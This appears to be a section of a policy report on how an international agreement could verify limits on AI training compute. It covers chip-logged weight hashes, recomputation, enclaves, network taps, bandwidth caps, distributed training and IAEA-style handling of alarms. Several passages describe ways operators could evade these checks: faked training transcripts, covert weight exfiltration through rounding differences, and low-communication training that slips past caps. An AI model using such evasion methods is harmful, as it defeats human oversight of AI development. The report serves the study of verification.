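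### Logs that the chip signs

A signature check also can't distinguish between two uses of the same software. A chip that generates answers for customers and one that generates attempts for a reinforcement learning run may draw current in the same way. To tell them apart, the verifier needs a record of what the chips computed.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), whose title refers to a large language model, set out the design on which much later work builds. The design relies on hashes, which are short strings of digits calculated from files. Anyone with a file can calculate its hash, but nobody can work back from the hash to the file or, in practice, find a different file with the same hash. An operator can therefore hand over a hash today, keep the file secret, and prove later that the file has not changed.

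The scheme has five steps:

1. At random moments, the chip's firmware, its built-in low-level software, pauses the chip and copies the part of the model's weights held in its memory. Shavit's examples assume one such snapshot per chip every ten days.
2. The firmware calculates a hash of the snapshot. It either stores the hash on the chip or signs it with the chip's private key and sends it to a server the verifier trusts. The snapshot itself stays in the operator's storage.
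3. For each training run, the operator keeps a transcript containing the settings, the data in order, and full copies of the weights at regular intervals. The verifier receives only hashes of the transcript.
4. The verifier picks chips at random and inspects them. An inspector checks the serial number, reads the stored hashes and looks for signs of tampering.
5. On computers that both sides trust, the operator produces the transcript that belongs to a sampled snapshot. The verifier repeats parts of the training and checks that the results match.

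If the operator has no valid transcript for a snapshot, the chip has done work the operator can't account for. A genuine transcript shows how large the run was.

One snapshot from one chip is enough to expose a run, so the verifier can inspect a sample. For a run spread over a year, Shavit's formula reduces to:

n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q)

- n is the number of chips the verifier inspects during the year.
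- p is the desired chance of catching the run, here 90%.
- q is the chance that a randomly chosen chip holds evidence. It equals the share of chips that took part in the run, multiplied by the 95% chance that such a chip saved a snapshot in the past month.

Each inspection misses the run with probability 1 − q, so all n miss it with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The table applies the formula to H100s working at full speed.

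| Limit on a training run | Inspections a year for 100,000 chips | Inspections a year for 20 million chips |
|---|---:|---:|
| 10^24 FLOP | 7,600 | 1,500,000 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 75 | 15,000 |

The second column of figures corresponds roughly to the world stock at the end of 2025. Shavit expects one inspector to check at least 1,000 chips a year. Enforcing a limit of 10^26 FLOP worldwide would then take about 15 inspectors, but the draft agreement's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would take about 1,500. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021. The formula covers only runs of at least twice the limit, because a snapshot taken before a run reaches the limit shows nothing illegal.

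Shavit acknowledges gaps in the design. Many older chips lack the necessary security features. The firmware also cannot easily distinguish training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt from logging until someone solved that problem.

### Repeating a sample of the work

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for controlling AI and found that three include re-running declared work. Re-running all of it would take as much computing as the original, so the verifier repeats random samples.

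Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, calculate that 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record if 0.1% of the records are false. The total number of records makes no difference. At a site with 10,000 H100s, a run of 10^24 FLOP would take up about 0.8% of a year's chip-days. If the operator used false records to hide the run, and each record represented the same amount of computing, 400 checks would give the same 96% chance.

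To check training, the verifier starts from one saved copy of the weights, trains on the recorded data and compares the result with the next saved copy. The two rarely match exactly because chips round numbers slightly differently from run to run, so the test has to allow a small difference. Operators also have to store many of these copies, each about 1.1 terabytes for a model with 70 billion weights.

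The tolerance gives a dishonest operator some room to cheat. Researchers have produced fake transcripts that passed the original version of this test, and Shavit knew of no method that was provably hard to fool. A partial remedy is to make the operator submit a hash of the data and settings before training starts, when it can't yet know what the snapshots will contain. This suits pre-training but not reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own training data along the way.

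Checking inference is simpler. The verifier runs a prompt and its recorded answer through the declared model in one forward pass, then compares the recorded tokens with the ones the model should have produced under the declared settings. *DiFR* (2025) treats this as a statistical test of whether the differences come from harmless rounding or from the operator using a different model, number format or settings.

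Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, developed a similar check to catch thieves who smuggle a model's weights out inside its answers. They tested it on open models with 3 billion to 30 billion weights and concluded that it could give strong protection at little extra cost to the company serving the model.

Rounding still leaves some room for hidden information. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, a site with 200,000 chips could get 40 megabits a second past such a check, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making inference more reproducible would reduce the amount that could be hidden. Inference can already give exactly the same result each time if the hardware, software and settings are identical. In 2026, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released software meant to do this for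 a frontier model with little loss of speed.

A matching answer proves that the model could have produced it as declared, but not that the chip did nothing else that day. The verifier still has to compare the time and energy the declared work should have taken with what the chips used. Re-running that work also makes the power-based limit on hidden computing much tighter.

### Attestation and secure enclaves

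Signed logs are worth little if the operator can change the software that writes them. Attestation is meant to prevent this. The manufacturer burns a secret number into each chip, and the chip uses it to sign a statement of which software it has loaded. An enclave also isolates a computation so that even the machine's owner can't read or alter it.

*Double Blind Evals* (2026) points out that these guarantees depend on all the software inside the enclave, from the firmware to the application. If one part leaks data or falsifies results, a valid signature proves only that the faulty software ran. Both sides therefore have to examine that software, or have some other reason to trust it.

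Baker and colleagues describe how chips could use these features to issue workload certificates. One certificate might confirm that a model came from particular code and data, and another that an answer came from a particular model. To show that no certificates are missing, the chip must also have secure boot, which lets it start only with approved system software. Otherwise the operator could switch the logging off.

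Microsoft's Azure already runs language models inside enclaves and publishes a list of approved models and software that customers can check, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026). *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that Google and Amazon rent out machines with enclaves but don't offer attested inference through their main AI services, and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI documents such a service.

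Large models also need protection that spans many chips. Nvidia's Vera Rubin system encrypts the links between 72 AI chips and 36 ordinary processors, and VentureBeat describes it as the first to offer enclaves across a whole rack. Nvidia says the system is in full production. A frontier training run would still use hundreds or thousands of these racks.

Companies designed these products mainly to protect customers from a dishonest cloud provider or a hacker, but a treaty verifier has to worry about a government that owns the building and can take the machines apart. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* reports that researchers with physical access to servers have defeated the attestation on current Intel, AMD and Nvidia hardware, and that Intel and AMD say their products are not designed to stop such attacks.

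Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features in current and next-generation AI chips will be robust enough. They cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in its own and AMD's security features in 2024. They also see a conflict of interest in chip design, because better security can slow a chip down or delay its release.

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) argues that verifiers should aim for tamper-evident chips, which only have to show signs of an attack when inspected, rather than tamper-proof ones, which would have to withstand every attack. The IAEA works to a similar standard. Shavit also relies on inspections, because most physical attacks damage the chip in ways that would be very hard to hide. But inspections bring foreign officials close to the machines, and operators have reasons to resist that.

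### What operators want to keep secret

A company's weights, training data and code are among its most valuable assets, and a rival that obtained them could skip years of work. A government may run intelligence or military work on the same kind of chip. Both may also fear the verifier's equipment because, as Baker and colleagues acknowledge, a sensor or network device could contain hidden functions for spying or sabotage.

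In the usual approach, the operator keeps its records but gives the verifier hashes of them while the work is going on. When the verifier wants to check a record, the operator sends it to a trusted cluster, a small group of computers that both sides have secured. The cluster confirms that the record matches its hash, repeats the work and reports little more than "pass" or "fail".

In Baker and colleagues' version, the verifier supplies and guards the cluster's computers, so it can trust the results. The operator controls the surrounding room, blocks radio signals and checks that nobody leaves with a storage device, so it can trust that its secrets stay inside. Harack and colleagues propose a similar neutral data center that the parties would build and secure together.

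Cankaya and colleagues apply the same thinking to the hashes. Their proposed device sits where data enters and leaves a site and hashes all the traffic. A passive optical splitter gives the operator a copy of everything the device sends to the verifier. The operator can then confirm that the device sends only hashes, and neither side has to trust the other's processors. The design still needs testing, and it assumes that inspectors have ruled out every other way to send data from the site.

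The two sides may also disagree about the tests. A verifier wants to keep some of them secret so the operator can't fake records to pass them, as the IAEA does with some of its detection methods. But the operator will be reluctant to give unknown code access to its weights. Restricting the output to "pass" or "fail" helps, because a secret test can then leak very little information.

Military sites are harder to check. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI chips away from other sensitive equipment, so that inspectors can visit without seeing it. They also suggest studying containerized data centers, which a military could move to undisclosed places after inspection. Checking the work after a delay might also help if the secrets lose their value quickly.

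Practical experience is limited so far. The UK's AI Security Institute worked with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined on a pilot that used enclaves to run confidential safety tests. All three had chosen to cooperate, so the pilot did not show whether the method would work against a rival state trying to hide a training run.

### What is ready and what needs new chips

Attested inference is the closest of these checks to use, though in a form that assumes the operator will not attack its own hardware. The checks that rivals would most need in an agreement are less mature. Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms for readiness and placed on-chip metering, which counts the operations a chip performs, among those that still need research. H100s already contain such counters, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and their readings would be weak evidence if the operator were determined to cheat.

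| Mechanism | State in late 2026 | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| Signature check with a current probe | Tested on one chip | No estimate |
| Recomputing declared inference | Tested on models with up to 30 billion weights, but needs a trusted cluster | No estimate |
| Attested inference | On sale from some cloud companies | Two to three years for a legal requirement (*Beyond Training*) |
| Devices outside the chip that record hashes of traffic | Designs, but no full demonstration | A few months of engineering for a demonstration (Cankaya and colleagues) |
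| Secure processor added beside existing chips | Design | Under two years to design and test, then time to install (Scher and Thiergart) |
| New metering built into chips | No working prototype | 18 months to four years to develop, then four more to spread (Ansari) |

The last estimate originally came from researchers at CNAS. If chip companies had begun at the start of 2027, the new chips would be in wide use between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. Harack and colleagues think simple devices outside the chip might be ready after several months of focused work, partly because older factories can make them and both sides can examine them more easily than an AI chip.

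New chips would also leave the existing ones unmonitored. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, and the world's stock at the end of 2025 was equivalent to about 20 million H100s. An agreement that had to start sooner would need equipment that inspectors could attach to machines already in use.

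## What network traffic shows, and training spread over many sites

Inspectors could also attach monitoring equipment to network cables. Operators can hide the content of their traffic by encrypting it, but inspectors could still measure how much data passes, when it passes and, in many networks, which addresses exchange it. The usefulness of these measurements depends on which cable inspectors monitor.

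| Traffic | During training | During inference | What a verifier outside the building can measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between chips in a cluster | Gradients at every iteration, plus constant exchanges between chips that share a copy of the model | Constant exchanges between chips that share a copy, plus stored results passing from prefill to decode | Nothing |
| Between sites | Gradients, if one run spans several sites | Usually little, apart from occasional copies of models and data | Volume, timing and often addresses |
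| Between a site and its users | Little | Text that follows demand, or much larger images and video | Volume, timing and often addresses |

Traffic between a site and its users is the easiest to observe, but it reveals little. A site that sends out almost no text may be training a model or running batch inference for its owner.

### Gradients compared with text

In the earlier example, 2,000 H100s train a model with 70 billion weights. Suppose each copy of the model takes up 16 chips, which have just enough memory for the 1.1 terabytes it needs. The site then trains 125 copies in parallel, and each copy must share 140 gigabytes of gradients in every iteration.

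Chips often average these gradients with a method called ring all-reduce, which Avesani, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *The Life of a Token*, explain step by step. The copies form a ring and cut their gradients into as many pieces as there are copies. The pieces travel around the ring once while each copy adds its own values, and a second time to distribute the totals. With n copies, each copy sends:

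data per iteration = 2 × (n − 1)/n × size of the gradients

For 125 copies, this comes to 278 gigabytes, which the 16 chips of each copy must together send every second if an iteration takes one second.

If the same 16 chips ran only prefill at full speed, they would process about 114,000 tokens a second. A token from a vocabulary of 128,000 fits in 17 bits, so the incoming text would amount to 0.24 megabytes a second. Training therefore needs more than a million times as much bandwidth as prefill. Decode is slower than prefill, so it needs even less bandwidth.

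### Why the contrast shrinks inside a cluster

Gradients make up a small part of the traffic in a training cluster. *UB-Mesh* (2025) attributes about 97% of the traffic to chips that split individual layers or long texts between them. In a small example from Avesani and colleagues, eight chips that share every layer combine 50 megabytes of results every 1.5 milliseconds during the forward pass, while eight chips that each hold a full copy of the same model exchange 256 megabytes of gradients only once per optimizer update.

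Inference produces much of the same traffic as training. According to *RAPID-LLM* (2025), it largely reuses the communication patterns of the forward pass. *Making Protocol Effects Explicit* (2026) lists the ways services split a model that is too large for one chip, each of which makes the chips exchange data while answering a request.

Services that run prefill and decode on separate chips add another heavy flow, because the prefill chips must send the decode chips the intermediate results stored for each token, known as the KV cache. For a 70-billion-weight Llama model and a prompt of about 4,000 tokens, *Topology-Aware Data Movement for Disaggregated GPU Inference* (2026) puts the cache at 1.3 gigabytes. The prompt itself takes up less than 10 kilobytes. Sixteen H100s running prefill at full speed would send about 37 gigabytes of cache a second, only seven or eight times less than the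 gradients in the example above. Some newer models have smaller caches, such as DeepSeek-V3, which needs 0.27 gigabytes for a prompt of the same length.

Records from a real service also show that this flow can be heavy. *An Optical KV Cache Network for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026) analysed a week of one application at Alibaba and found that moving the cache typically took slightly longer than prefill. One reason is that when an AI agent adds a short result to a long conversation, the chips process only the new tokens but often move the cache for the whole conversation.

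Training and inference traffic still differ in some ways. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes the software that Meta uses for both. Meta's training jobs send medium to large flows among chips working in step, while inference sends small to medium messages that must arrive quickly. When a model routes tokens between specialised parts called experts, each exchange carries a few megabytes. Gradient exchanges also repeat on a schedule, whereas caches move when requests arrive and vary in size with the length of the request. A verifier could look for these patterns, but only from inside the site.

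Meta's largest training jobs span several neighbouring buildings, so some of their traffic runs through cables between them, where a tap would be easier to install. Inference may eventually use such cables heavily too. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026) calculates that one copy of a current model can produce 60 gigabits of cache a second from long prompts, too much for a typical machine's connection to another data center. It argues that the smaller caches of next-generation models could be sent over such a connection.

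### Network taps

Baker and colleagues consider two places for taps inside a cluster. A tap on the links between individual chips would record the most, but these links carry terabytes a second, use proprietary designs and are hard to modify. Taps between servers are more practical because the equipment is more modular and carries around 100 gigabytes a second, but they miss traffic between chips in the same server.

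Even at 100 gigabytes a second, a tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it would have to keep random samples or process the data as it passed. The samples would include the small programs that tell each chip what to calculate. The verifier could use computers that both sides trust to rerun some of these programs and compare the rest with the operator's declaration. Nobody yet knows how to confirm from such samples that a cluster ran only the declared code.

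Encryption hinders this analysis more than it hinders measuring volume. Baker and colleagues suggest that the operator could disclose the keys only to chips under its own supervision, or leave encryption between chips off in normal operation. The second option gives up some of the protection of secure enclaves.

### A cap on bandwidth

A verifier could also limit the traffic instead of interpreting it. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing a declared site into pods of about 128 chips. Chips in the same pod would keep their fast connections, but each pod could exchange very little data with anything outside it. The limit would leave enough bandwidth for the text that inference takes in and produces, but not for the gradients that training would have to send between pods. Inspectors and cameras could check the cables without learning anything about the operator's models, data or code.

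Scher and Thiergart calculate an illustrative cap from Meta's published figures for Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion weights:

1. In ordinary training, each pod must send about 810 gigabytes of gradients every 6.2 seconds and receive as much in return. That takes 131 gigabytes a second in each direction.
2. Methods that save bandwidth might make each exchange 100 times smaller and 100 times rarer, which reduces the requirement to 13.1 megabytes a second.
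3. To make even this kind of training about 100 times slower, the cap must be about 100 times lower again. They round it to 125 kilobytes a second, or 1 megabit.
4. Inference on the same model needs at most about 85 kilobytes a second per pod, so it fits under the cap.

The original gap between gradient traffic and text traffic was a factor of 1.5 million. Allowing for better methods reduces it to a factor of about 150, and the cap leaves inference only about 50% more bandwidth than it needs.

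A single cap would not suit every model. A model with 70 billion weights needs about a sixth as much arithmetic per token, so the same pod could process nearly six times as much text and would need about 4 megabits a second. Scher and Thiergart would set limits according to each pod's declared work. They expect compression to shrink text well below 17 bits per token.

Legitimate users would face other costs:

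- Loading Llama 3.1 405B into a pod would take about 75 days. Scher and Thiergart therefore want a switch that allows a fast connection occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. The verifier would need to watch those periods closely, because a model's gradients are about the same size as its weights.
- A 1.3-gigabyte cache would take about three hours to leave a pod, so a service would have to keep prefill and decode in the same pod.
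- Images, audio and video could exceed the cap. Some pods might handle them under extra oversight, but Scher and Thiergart accept that an agreement may have to block such output at many sites.

The pod size is also a problem for the draft agreement's much lower ceiling. At 40% efficiency, 128 H100s can reach 10^24 FLOP in about seven and a half months without sending gradients outside the pod. A 16-chip pod would take five years, but Scher and Thiergart expect large models to run less efficiently in small pods.

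Scher and Thiergart give other drawbacks. A hidden radio link as fast as a 5G phone's could defeat the cap, so each pod might need a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. A government that left the agreement could easily restore the fast connections. The cap would also do little if developers came to use most of their computing to generate synthetic data, which can be done within the limit. Even so, Scher and Thiergart rated the approach highly feasible in 2024 and estimated that it would take less than two years to prepare. MIRI's March 2026 summary of their work still includes bandwidth limits but lists progress in distributed training as a core challenge.

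### Training with little communication

In low-communication training, each site trains its own copy of the model for many iterations and then shares a summary, often compressed, of how the weights changed. The best-known family of methods is DiLoCo (distributed low-communication).

In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) describe what they call the largest training run of this kind to date and compare it with two earlier ones. The FLOP totals below assume the usual 6 FLOP per weight per token.

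| Run over the internet | Weights | Tokens | Total FLOP | Share of time spent computing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1.0 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 82% |
| Psyche Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | Not given |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 94.5% |

Training Covenant-72B took about half the computing that the draft agreement would allow for a single run. Up to 20 participants contributed at a time, most with eight Nvidia B200 chips each. They trained for 20 minutes, exchanged updates for about 70 seconds and started again. Compression made each update more than 146 times smaller, and no participant needed more than 500 megabits a second to download or 110 to upload.

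Covenant-72B performed about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a conventional data center on nearly twice as much text. It scored 67.1% against Llama 2's 65.6% on a broad test of knowledge, but did slightly worse on several tests of common sense. The two models learned from different data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the training method. Llama 2 also dates from 2023, and training Llama 3.1 405B took about 80 times as much computing as training Covenant-72B.

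Leading developers are interested in these methods for reasons unrelated to secrecy. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a Google team divided training among groups of chips that don't wait for one another, so a fault in one group doesn't stop the rest. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips, splitting the work among 16 groups raised the share of time spent on useful work from 40% to 86%. The real experiments used only thousands of chips, and the models performed about as well as conventionally trained ones. If this becomes normal practice, even permitted training will produce less traffic between groups, and the chips across a site may no longer share the rhythm used to detect training with a power meter.

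Spreading a run over many sites still wastes computing. Rahman (2026) modelled the losses in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* The largest loss usually came from combining copies of the model that had drifted apart, which wasted between 10% and 85% of the computing in the cases he considered. At 100 megabits a second, the hardware for a large run cost about three times as much as it would at a single site. These figures are uncertain because Rahman extrapolated from experiments with at most 16 billion weights and 16 copies.

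### What this does to monitoring and caps

A verifier who monitors internet traffic would have much less to find. INTELLECT-1 exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes, and an operator could probably mask even that pattern, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025). Rahman finds that a small site could take part in a large run with less bandwidth than an average American household connection. Because the content would be encrypted, the verifier could analyse only the traffic's volume and routing, and Rahman concludes that monitoring these would probably not work.

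The cap inside declared sites would work better. If the Covenant-72B participants had been limited to 1 megabit a second and had changed nothing else, each 70-second exchange would have taken between two and ten hours, depending on whether uploads or downloads were the bottleneck. The whole run would have taken roughly 7 to 28 times as long. This delay is serious but well short of the hundredfold slowdown that Scher and Thiergart wanted, and better compression would shorten it.

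No such cap would apply at a site the verifier doesn't know about. Rahman judges it infeasible to keep fast internet connections away from small hidden sites, because these sites would look like any other broadband customer. He also finds that clusters below the draft agreement's threshold of 16 H100-equivalents could together exceed the agreement's training ceiling. To make this harder, he proposes that states register clusters by memory as well as computing power.

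His preferred defences are chip tracking, whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work. Distributed training is inefficient, so an operator needs more chips and has more purchases to hide, which makes chip tracking more effective. Ansari is more pessimistic and warns that the physical signs of frontier training could fade within a decade if distributed methods continue to scale.

### Runs split among cloud providers

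An operator could also rent chips from several cloud companies and keep each part of a run below the limit. Seferis and Fist (2026) argue in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that the companies could detect this if they shared information. They compare this to banks looking for customers who split a large payment into many small ones.

In the first stage of Seferis and Fist's two-stage method, each provider checks a customer's job against three thresholds: total operations, operations per second and bandwidth between machines. The provider classifies a job that exceeds all three as training, and a job that exceeds one or two as potential training. The threshold for total operations has to be far below the legal limit so that it also catches the parts of a training run that has been split up. For a legal limit of 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest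 a threshold of 10^24.

In the second stage, the providers or a central body combine the records for each customer. They add up jobs that ran one after another, and jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a set amount of data. If the total exceeds the limit on operations or speed, inspectors investigate.

Seferis and Fist argue that disguise can't defeat the thresholds, because a customer can add misleading activity but can't remove the computing that training requires. They acknowledge an exception for training whose parts exchange almost no data, but thought this unlikely at the frontier, partly because the experiments they knew of had used only four servers and cut communication about 500-fold. Covenant-72B has since cut communication over 4,000-fold, compared with a full exchange at every iteration, by compressing updates and exchanging them only once every 30 iterations.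 Its updates were still large enough to measure, but to detect such training, providers would need a much lower threshold for data exchange, which more innocent transfers would exceed.

The second stage depends entirely on the first, because if one provider fails to recognise its part of a run, that part never enters the total. Low thresholds reduce this risk but flag much inference. Seferis and Fist count the operations a job could theoretically perform, so 2,000 H100s would pass 10^24 operations in six days whatever they were doing. If the legal limit were the draft agreement's 10^24, the matching threshold of 10^22 would flag the same chips in under an hour and a half. The providers would then need the processor-level classifiers described earlier to separate training from inference, and those classifiers also produce false alarms.

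Seferis and Fist accept extra inspections because they expect fewer than ten providers to be able to host frontier training. Their method assumes that those providers are honest and only the customer might cheat. But under an agreement between rival states, a government could order its cloud companies to leave a job out of their reports. The scheme would also require American and Chinese companies to identify customers in the same way and send their records to a common body, which Seferis and Fist consider the main political obstacle.

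## From an alarm to a finding of breach

Every detector described so far raises some false alarms, and a verifier watching hundreds of sites will see many of them. Before it accuses anyone, the verifier has to work out how likely an alarm is to be right and then collect enough evidence to settle the question, and at the largest sites it may have less than an hour to do this.

### How often an alarm is right

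Suppose 500 sites all comply with the agreement and each has a power meter at its boundary. Kimpson and colleagues' detector scores one five-minute window at a time, so it runs 288 tests a day at each site and 144,000 across all sites. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the verifier gets about 1,440 false alarms a day. Their one-day test combines the windows and has a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per site. If the verifier runs it once a day at every site, it gets a false alarm about once every two days.

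Now suppose that some sites are cheating. Bayes' rule gives the share of alarms that are right:

share of alarms that are right = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

- b is the base rate, the share of sites that are cheating.
- d is the detection rate.
- f is the false-alarm rate.

The one-day test caught 87% of simulated runs with the strongest disguise. If one of 500 sites uses that disguise, the verifier can expect 0.87 correct alarms and 0.50 false ones a day, so about 64% of alarms are correct. If only one site in 5,000 uses it, that share drops to 15%, even though the detector is equally accurate.

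| Share of sites cheating | Single five-minute alarm is right | One-day alarm is right |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 in 50 | 36% | 95% |
| 1 in 500 | 5% | 64% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 0.5% | 15% |
| 1 in 50,000 | 0.05% | 2% |

A higher detection rate would hardly change these figures. With one cheat in 500, a one-day test that caught every run would raise the share of correct alarms from 64% to 67%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would raise it to 95%.

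The false-alarm rate is uncertain because three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days are consistent with a true rate between 0.05% and 0.44%. An alarm at one of the 500 sites would be right 78% of the time at the lowest of these rates and 28% of the time at the highest.

Nobody knows the base rate either, and rival governments will disagree about it. A government that suspects one in ten of its rival's sites would conclude that a one-day alarm was 99% likely to be right, while one that suspects one in 5,000 would put the chance at 15%. Both calculations would be correct, so the governments will agree only when the evidence is strong enough to outweigh their different starting points.

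### Why a verifier might restart the test

The one-day test is "anytime-valid", so leaving it running doesn't raise its total false-alarm rate. It tracks a product of multipliers, which at a compliant site behaves like the stake of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets everything on each window at fair odds. The stake has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever reaching $1,000, the alarm level. Across 500 compliant sites, the expected total is at most half a false alarm, however many years the tests run.

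The drawback is that the gambler usually loses money while a site is compliant. Under the betting rule Kimpson and colleagues chose, the stake typically shrinks by about 18% per window, to around 10^−24 dollars after a day. If the site then switches to training, the gambler has to win back all of that loss before the test can raise an alarm. Even if every window of the new run outscored all the permitted windows used for comparison, this would take about an hour and a half after one compliant day and 20 days after a compliant year.

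Restarting the test resets the stake to $1, but each new test has its own 0.1% chance of a false alarm. The table shows this trade-off for 500 sites and an undisguised run whose windows all score that high.

| The verifier restarts the test | False alarms a year, at most | Longest typical delay before an alarm |
|---|---:|---:|
| Every day | 183 | 1.4 hours |
| Every week | 26 | 9 hours |
| Every 30 days | 6 | 37 hours |
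| Never | 0.5 in total | 20 days after a year, and growing |

The verifier also has to restart a test after a false alarm, because a test that has already crossed its threshold can't raise another alarm.

The 0.1% guarantee assumes that false alarms in different windows are independent. Kimpson and colleagues note that this assumption may not hold at a real site, where some background load could persist for weeks. A compliant service with a steady prefill cycle might set off the alarm every day, so the verifier's false alarms could come mostly from a few sites.

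### What a second signal adds

Combining evidence is easier with odds. If one site in 500 is cheating, the odds that any particular site is cheating are 1 to 499. A one-day alarm is 870 times as likely at a cheating site as at a compliant one (87% divided by 0.1%), so it multiplies those odds by 870, to about 1.7 to 1.

Suppose the verifier then uses a second detector that flags 90% of training and 5% of permitted activity. If it also raises an alarm, the odds that the site is cheating are multiplied by 18 and reach 31 to 1, a 97% chance. If it raises no alarm, the chance falls from 64% to about 16%.

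This multiplication is valid only if the two detectors make their mistakes independently. Suppose the first alarm came from a compliant site with a steady prefill cycle, and the second detector is a classifier that also tends to mistake prefill for training. Among compliant sites that set off the first alarm, it might flag 60% instead of 5%. The second alarm then multiplies the odds by only 1.5, and the chance of cheating rises from 64% to 72%. The verifier therefore needs to measure how often the second detector is wrong at sites where the first one was wrong, which it can do only by running both at sites known to be compliant.

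Repeating a measurement has the same limit. The IAEA (2022) distinguishes random errors, which shrink as inspectors take more measurements, from systematic errors, which stay the same however often they measure. A week of alarms from one meter may be the same systematic error repeated 2,000 times. A meter in the racks is a weak check on a meter at the boundary if both respond to the same rhythm in permitted work. Chips missing from the register, or a record that doesn't match when the verifier recomputes it, are better second signals because their errors have different causes.

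### The tremor near Novaya Zemlya

In 1997 the United States linked two signals that turned out to be unrelated. Russia had signed the treaty banning nuclear tests in 1996. In mid-August 1997 American intelligence detected activity at Russia's test site on the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya, and on 16 August seismometers recorded a small tremor in the same region. CIA analysts first told senior officials that the tremor was a nuclear explosion, according to RFE/RL. Russia denied this and demanded an apology.

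Seismologists could soon tell that the tremor was an earthquake. A prototype of the treaty's data centre automatically located it under the Kara Sea in about an hour (Richards and Kim, 1997). The nearest seismic array in the monitoring network was out of operation, so researchers turned to a station outside the network, in northern Finland, that had recorded both the tremor and an earlier Soviet nuclear test. Seismic events send out fast compression waves and slower shear waves, and the gap between their arrivals grows with distance. The gap was about eight seconds longer for the tremor than for the test, so the tremor could not have come from the test site. Its compression waves were also weak relative to its shear waves, as is typical of an earthquake, and a small aftershock followed about four hours later.

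The American government took much longer to reach a conclusion. At the end of August its spokesmen were still saying the event had "explosive characteristics". On 4 November, 80 days after the tremor, the CIA (1997) announced the conclusions of an outside panel. The panel agreed that Russia had carried out weapons-related experiments at the site in mid-August, but found that the tremor was almost certainly unconnected with them and not nuclear. It declined to say from the seismic data whether the tremor was an earthquake or a non-nuclear explosion.

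Base rates help explain the mistake. According to the Arms Control Association's *Testing the CTB Regime*, about 50 natural seismic events stronger than this one occur every day. With so many, some will coincide with activity at a test site by chance. The first estimate of this event's location was too uncertain to rule out the site, so the coincidence looked like confirmation until a better estimate ruled the site out.

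The CIA thought the episode showed how hard it is to identify very small tests. But Richards and Kim thought the instruments had worked very well and that the government lacked a good way to bring technical evidence to decision-makers. They also warned that officials may have to decide before the best data arrive, which can take days or weeks.

### Anomalies and violations in nuclear safeguards

The IAEA uses accounts and inspections to check that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons. These nuclear safeguards have formal steps between a suspicion and a finding. In the IAEA's glossary, an "implementation issue" is anything that needs clarification or follow-up. A "discrepancy" is an inconsistency in the records, or between the records and what inspectors observe. An "anomaly" is an unusual condition that might result from diversion, or a problem that prevents the agency from reaching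 a conclusion. Possible anomalies include evidence of tampering with the agency's cameras and a refusal to let inspectors in. Only "non-compliance" means the state has violated its obligations.

The agency generally accepts a false-alarm probability of about 1% when it tests whether material is missing, to limit the number of cases it has to investigate. An AI verifier that ran 144,000 tests a day would need a much lower rate.

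Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, explains how an unresolved anomaly can become a finding. IAEA inspectors report to the agency's director general, who reports to its Board of Governors, which decides. The board can act if the agency is unable to verify that there has been no diversion. It doesn't have to prove diversion, which the negotiators of the rules thought would rarely be possible. Before acting, the board must give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it, and the agency should seriously investigate any reasonable explanation. The usual standard in international fact-finding is the balance of probabilities, so the board needs enough evidence to conclude that diversion is more likely than not.

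Taken literally, that standard would let a verifier find a breach from a single one-day alarm if one site in 500 were cheating, but not if one in 5,000 were. A finding should not depend on a guess about the base rate. To make someone who starts with an estimate of one in 5,000 95% confident of a breach, the verifier needs further evidence about 110 times as likely at a cheating site as at a compliant one.

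Even a real breach may not lead to a finding. South Korea in 2004 and Egypt between 2005 and 2008 had failed to declare nuclear material or activities. The board considered both cases very serious but did not find non-compliance. Carlson lists poor training, misunderstandings and weak regulators among the causes of such failures. An AI operator that installs new software and forgets to declare it could be in a similar position. Other failures, such as hiding a uranium enrichment plant, are so serious that the board would presume diversion. An undeclared hall with 100,000 AI chips might deserve the same presumption. By 2022 the agency had reported six states for non-compliance: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria.

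### From the alarm to an inspection

A verifier of an AI agreement could follow up an alarm in six steps, which become more expensive and more intrusive as they go on. A convincing innocent explanation at any step would end the inquiry.

1. Recheck the instrument. The verifier confirms that the seal is intact, compares the meter with a second one on the same cable, and checks whether the signal matches a rhythm that the site's equipment is known to produce. It should keep the odd reading even if it finds no fault. The IAEA warns that discarding unexplained outliers makes measurements look more consistent than they are.
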